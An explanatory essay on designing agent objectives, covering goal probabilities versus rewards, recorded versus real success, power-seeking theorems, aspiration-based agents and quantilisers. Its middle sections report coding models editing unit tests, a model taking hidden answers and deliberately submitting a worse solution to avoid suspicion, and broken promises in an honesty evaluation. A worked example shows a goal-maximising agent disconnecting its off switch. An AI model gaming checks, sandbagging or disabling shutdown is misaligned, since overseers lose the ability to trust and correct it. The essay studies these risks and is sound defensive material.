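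But a designer who uses this goal and leaves out the weights has in effect made them equal. Every run that misses the goal set scores 0, so an injury counts as much as a late parcel. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors. If it takes the short one, which runs past a staircase, it delivers the parcel on time in 99% of runs and falls on someone in the other 1%. If it takes the longer one, it delivers on time in 95% of runs and late in the rest, and never falls. The robot takes the short corridor, because 0.99 is higher than 0.95.

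A success probability is also easy to understand and can be checked by testing. If a robot succeeds in 940 of 1,000 test runs, its success rate is about 94%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. An average reward of 3.7 means little to anyone who hasn't read the reward function. However, testing requires many runs when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

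Because a probability can't exceed 1, no single outcome can be valuable enough to outweigh all the others. An agent that maximises an unbounded reward would give up a certain reward of 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of 2 million, while one that maximises a goal probability never gives up certain success for a gamble. But the bound limits only the value of success, and the agent may still put any amount of effort into achieving it.

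If the agent receives the goal reward only the first time it reaches the goal, it can't increase its total reward by leaving and coming back. Repetition can still help if the agent can retry the check that decides whether it has reached the goal. Suppose a checker passes 1% of wrong answers at random and the agent may submit as many answers as it likes. After 300 wrong answers, the chance that at least one has passed is about 95%.

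Finally, a goal carries over to new environments. "Reach the door of flat 12" makes sense in any building, while a penalty tuned to one building can fail in the next. But the agent's learned behaviour may not carry over. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. A new building may also contain a glass cabinet the designer never considered. Neither the goal nor a reward gives the robot a reason to avoid it, unless the reward includes a general penalty for damage.

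### The agent maximises recorded success

A sensor, a program or a person has to decide whether a run succeeded. An agent that learns from those decisions maximises the probability that the checker records a success. Let $p$ be the probability of real success, $m$ the share of real successes that the checker misses, and $f$ the share of failures that it passes. Then

$$\Pr(\text{recorded success}) = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-m-f)\,p.$$

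If $m$ and $f$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, this probability increases with $p$. Random errors then slow learning but don't change the ranking of policies. The ranking can change when the agent's behaviour affects how often the checker is wrong.

Suppose a coding agent's honest attempts solve a task 80% of the time, and the tests reject 2% of correct programs and pass 5% of incorrect ones. Honest work then passes with probability $0.05 + 0.93 \times 0.8 = 0.794$. If the agent can instead edit the tests, and doing so yields a pass 99% of the time, editing is the better policy under the recorded objective, even though it never solves the task.

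Suppose people audit a share $a$ of the runs and an audit always exposes an edited test. Editing then passes with probability $0.99(1-a)$, and honest work is more likely to pass once $a$ exceeds about 20%. Cheating is more attractive on tasks the agent is worse at, so those tasks need more audits. If honest work solves a task only 10% of the time, it passes with probability 0.143, and people must audit about 86% of runs before editing loses its advantage.

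### Models that satisfy the check instead of the task

Current models routinely take such shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases, training on the test set and playing down problems as ways they try to score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood trained on programming tasks. A solution earned the reward if it passed the unit tests, which are short programs that check a piece of code, regardless of how the model had produced it. Both models learned to edit the test files.

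They also cite cases from other developers and evaluators. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that reasoning models trained on programming tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. In June 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

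These cases show that models can exploit a check, but a high score alone doesn't show whether a model is pursuing the task or the check, because both lead to the same behaviour wherever the check is correct. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

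$$\text{rate}(\text{grader for, users against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader over users, and a negative gap means the reverse. The documents need to describe the grader and users as wanting different things, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. Models made similar inferences in earlier trials with a single authority.

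The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, two directions of preference, and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

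They then applied the method to honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
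|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the other checkpoint when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour depended on believing that the grader did so, so a test of honesty under such a grader would have given a misleadingly good result. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

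The method also distinguished Redwood's test-editing models from the originals. On short Python tasks, the mean gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the model based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood also reported that training seemed to have had a stronger effect on the gpt-oss-120b model.

The evidence that training increases the gap comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The method also had trouble with a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to please users, showing it siding slightly with the grader on three of the four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training. The changes between checkpoints are more convincing than the size of any one gap, because unintended differences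 between the documents could bias a single gap but would affect every checkpoint.

A graded reward needs a grader too, so none of this favours it over a goal. But it does mean that a designer can't fix a weak check by training harder on it, because an agent that already follows the grader may learn only to recognise when it is being checked.

### Effort near certainty

A bounded objective doesn't limit effort. Suppose an agent's work contains a fault with probability 0.5, and each check cuts the chance of failure tenfold. After $n$ checks, the agent succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5 \times 10^{-n}$.

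| Checks | Chance of failure | Gain from the last check | Success probability minus 0.001 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.9965 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 | 0.99595 |

An agent that only maximises the probability of reaching the goal never stops checking, because every check raises that probability a little. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the agent stops after three checks, since a fourth would raise the probability by only 0.00045. If the agent makes one check per step, a discount factor of 0.999 also makes it stop after three.

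A rough penalty for checking is still useful, because making it ten times smaller leads to only one more check. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent uses up. If it counts only the agent's own time, and each check also interrupts a colleague for an hour, the agent will still interrupt the colleague three times.

### What the power-seeking theorems imply

Some researchers fear that a capable agent would resist being switched off, or gather resources at people's expense, because doing so helps with almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

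The two-route example can show this incentive. Suppose an operator switches the agent off with probability 0.01 after each failed patient try. Always-patient then reaches the goal with probability $0.1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.99)$, or about 0.917, the same value as with a discount factor of 0.99, but with a real operator in place of the imaginary clock. Suppose the agent can also disconnect the switch, which takes one step, during which the operator may still act. If it disconnects the switch and then tries patient until it succeeds, it reaches the goal with probability 0.99. An agent that maximises the goal probability therefore disconnects the switch. A penalty of 0.1 for disconnecting would remove the incentive, because it would reduce the value of this plan to 0.89, and quick already offers 0.9.

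If the agent receives a reward only when it first enters the goal, it gains nothing by staying on afterwards, so its incentive to avoid being switched off ends there. The average-reward version gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent reaches the goal, so the incentive continues if switching the agent off also stops the reward. Two formulations that give the same probability of reaching the goal in the original MDP can therefore lead to different behaviour once someone adds an off switch.

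Adding "switched off" to the goal set doesn't help, because the agent could then succeed with certainty by switching itself off at the start. Leaving interrupted runs out of the average is no better, because the agent could improve its average by getting the operator to interrupt the runs that are going badly.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how common such incentives are across reward functions. They define a state's power roughly as the best value the agent can get from that state, averaged over many reward functions. They prove that in certain environments, for a given set of rewards, at least half of the ways to reassign those rewards to the states favour the action that keeps more options open. When the objective is average reward, this usually means avoiding shutdown.

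When the goal set contains one state, reassigning the rewards only changes which state is the goal. In one example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can't leave a room once inside. If we make each of the seven states beyond the start the goal in turn, shutting down is the best choice for one goal, going left for three and going right for three. Six of the seven goals therefore require the agent to stay on.

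Turner and colleagues also show that more reward functions favour the right-hand room than the left, because the agent can remain in either of the inner states on the right but in only one on the left. That advantage disappears when the agent has to reach the goal only once, because it then matters only which states the agent can reach, not where it can stay. The count is then three goals for each room.

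We cannot infer from the count which goal a designer will choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, and that their results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. The action that leads to the state with more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their environments, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but when the rewards are drawn at random, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3.

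Thorstad objects that what is true of most reassigned rewards is little evidence of how a particular agent will behave. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to enter it. If that conclusion seems wrong because the states in Dreamland are much alike, we should also doubt the argument that a single shutdown state is unattractive.

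This objection is strong against conclusions about agents in general, but it doesn't affect the off-switch calculation. The goal there is fixed, so adding any number of dream states outside the goal set would not make them attractive.

Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A pure goal-probability maximiser has no competing values, so it would rob the bank if that raised its chance of success by one in a million. The bank example is a good argument for including other values in an agent's objective. Thorstad's broader point still applies, because we would need a separate argument to show that a catastrophic amount of power would raise the chance of delivering a parcel.

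In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

A designer can penalise power-seeking, as with the switch, but the penalty also depends on a check. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warn that negative feedback on visible power-seeking could end up rewarding agents for seeking power discreetly.

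### Designs that do not maximise

Some designers try to avoid extreme behaviour by having the agent aim for a particular level of success instead of the highest one. In an aspiration-based design, the agent tries to match a given expected total, such as a success probability.

Suppose the agent in the two-route example has two steps and a target of 0.82. It works as follows:

1. It computes the range of success probabilities that each action leaves open. Quick gives exactly 0.9. Patient gives 0.19 if the agent chooses patient again and 0.91 if it then chooses quick.
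2. It picks patient, because its range contains 0.82. The target lies seven eighths of the way from 0.19 to 0.91.
3. If the try fails, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range for one remaining step. That range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the new target is 0.8.
4. No single action gives 0.8, so it chooses quick with probability 7/8 and patient otherwise.

The overall success probability is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$, as required. In any finite process that can't return to an earlier state, the method achieves any target probability between the lowest and highest achievable values, provided the agent's model is correct.

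An agent could hit the target more simply by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising its chance of success, but this would be dangerous. An agent with a target for the global temperature might cause an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. The step-by-step method leaves the agent free to choose among moderate actions, and the designer can use this freedom to favour those with fewer side effects.

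An exact target is an odd way to ask for success, because an agent that would otherwise exceed it has to fail on purpose. In the last step above, the agent chooses patient one time in eight just to lower its chances. A target range reduces this problem. In the example with repeated checks, a range from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent stop after two checks, when its probability of success is 0.995. Without the upper limit, it could keep checking.

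Another way to limit optimisation is to use a quantiliser, which starts from a base distribution of behaviour that the designer trusts, such as the solutions human programmers write. It ranks this behaviour by expected success and draws at random from the best fraction $q$, weighted by the base distribution. No behaviour is then more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the expected amount of some unknown harm is $c$ under the base distribution, it is at most $c/q$ under the quantiliser.

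Suppose one human solution in 10,000 passes by editing the tests. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ edits the tests at most once in 1,000 tasks on average, whereas a maximiser does so every time if editing gives the highest pass rate. But the protection weakens over many decisions, and with 100 independent tasks the chance of at least one edited test can reach 9.5%. It also disappears if the base distribution is bad. If 10% of the base solutions edit the tests, the best tenth may all be solutions that do so.

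An agent that doesn't maximise can still be unsafe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorems to such agents. In one example, a game character can be caught by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two orders where being caught is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four.

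Quantilisers with a uniform base distribution provably share this tendency. A quantiliser's safety therefore comes from the trusted behaviour in its base distribution, not from random choice alone. Like the earlier theorems, this result counts possible values and doesn't predict what an agent with a particular goal will do.

### A checklist

A designer can work through the choice in this order:

1. Could the agent get a recorded success without a real one? If so, secure the check. If that isn't possible, maximise neither a goal probability nor a reward that depends on the check. Use a quantiliser with a trusted base distribution, or have a person approve each result.
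2. Are all successes about equally good, and all failures about equally bad? If so, use a goal probability.
3. If outcomes differ in ways that you can value, use a reward. If success matters most but costs also count, combine a value for success with those costs.
4. Has someone set a limit on a probability, such as the chance of an injury? Keep that limit as a separate constraint.
5. What would the agent do to raise its success probability from 0.999 to 0.9999? If you would object, add a cost for effort or an upper limit.

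For the delivery robot near the stairs, the check is fairly secure if the recipient confirms each delivery with a code that the robot doesn't have. A plain goal probability fails on the second question, because a fall is much worse than a late parcel. Suppose the designer values an on-time delivery at 1, a late one at 0.5 and a fall at $-F$. The short corridor is then worth $0.99 - 0.01F$ and the long one 0.975, so the robot takes the long corridor if $F$ is above 1.5. Any realistic value for an injury is far above that. If the building's owner allows at most one fall in 10,000 deliveries, that limit becomes a constraint. The robot might keep a lift waiting all morning to raise its chance of success by a fraction of a percent, so the designer should also subtract reward for the time it occupies shared equipment. The result combines a reward with a constraint.

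The coding agent fails the first question if it can edit the tests. The designer should store the tests where the agent can't change them, hide some of them, limit the number of submissions, and audit a sample of the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions show that hiding the tests may not be enough if the agent can run code alongside them.

Once the check is secure, a goal probability suits a task where a program either works or is useless. If users also care about speed or readability, the designer needs a graded reward, with a separate check for each grade. A penalty for computing time stops the agent from testing forever. On tasks that the agent rarely solves honestly, a person should review every change before anyone relies on it, because exploiting even a small weakness in the tests may be more likely to succeed than honest work.
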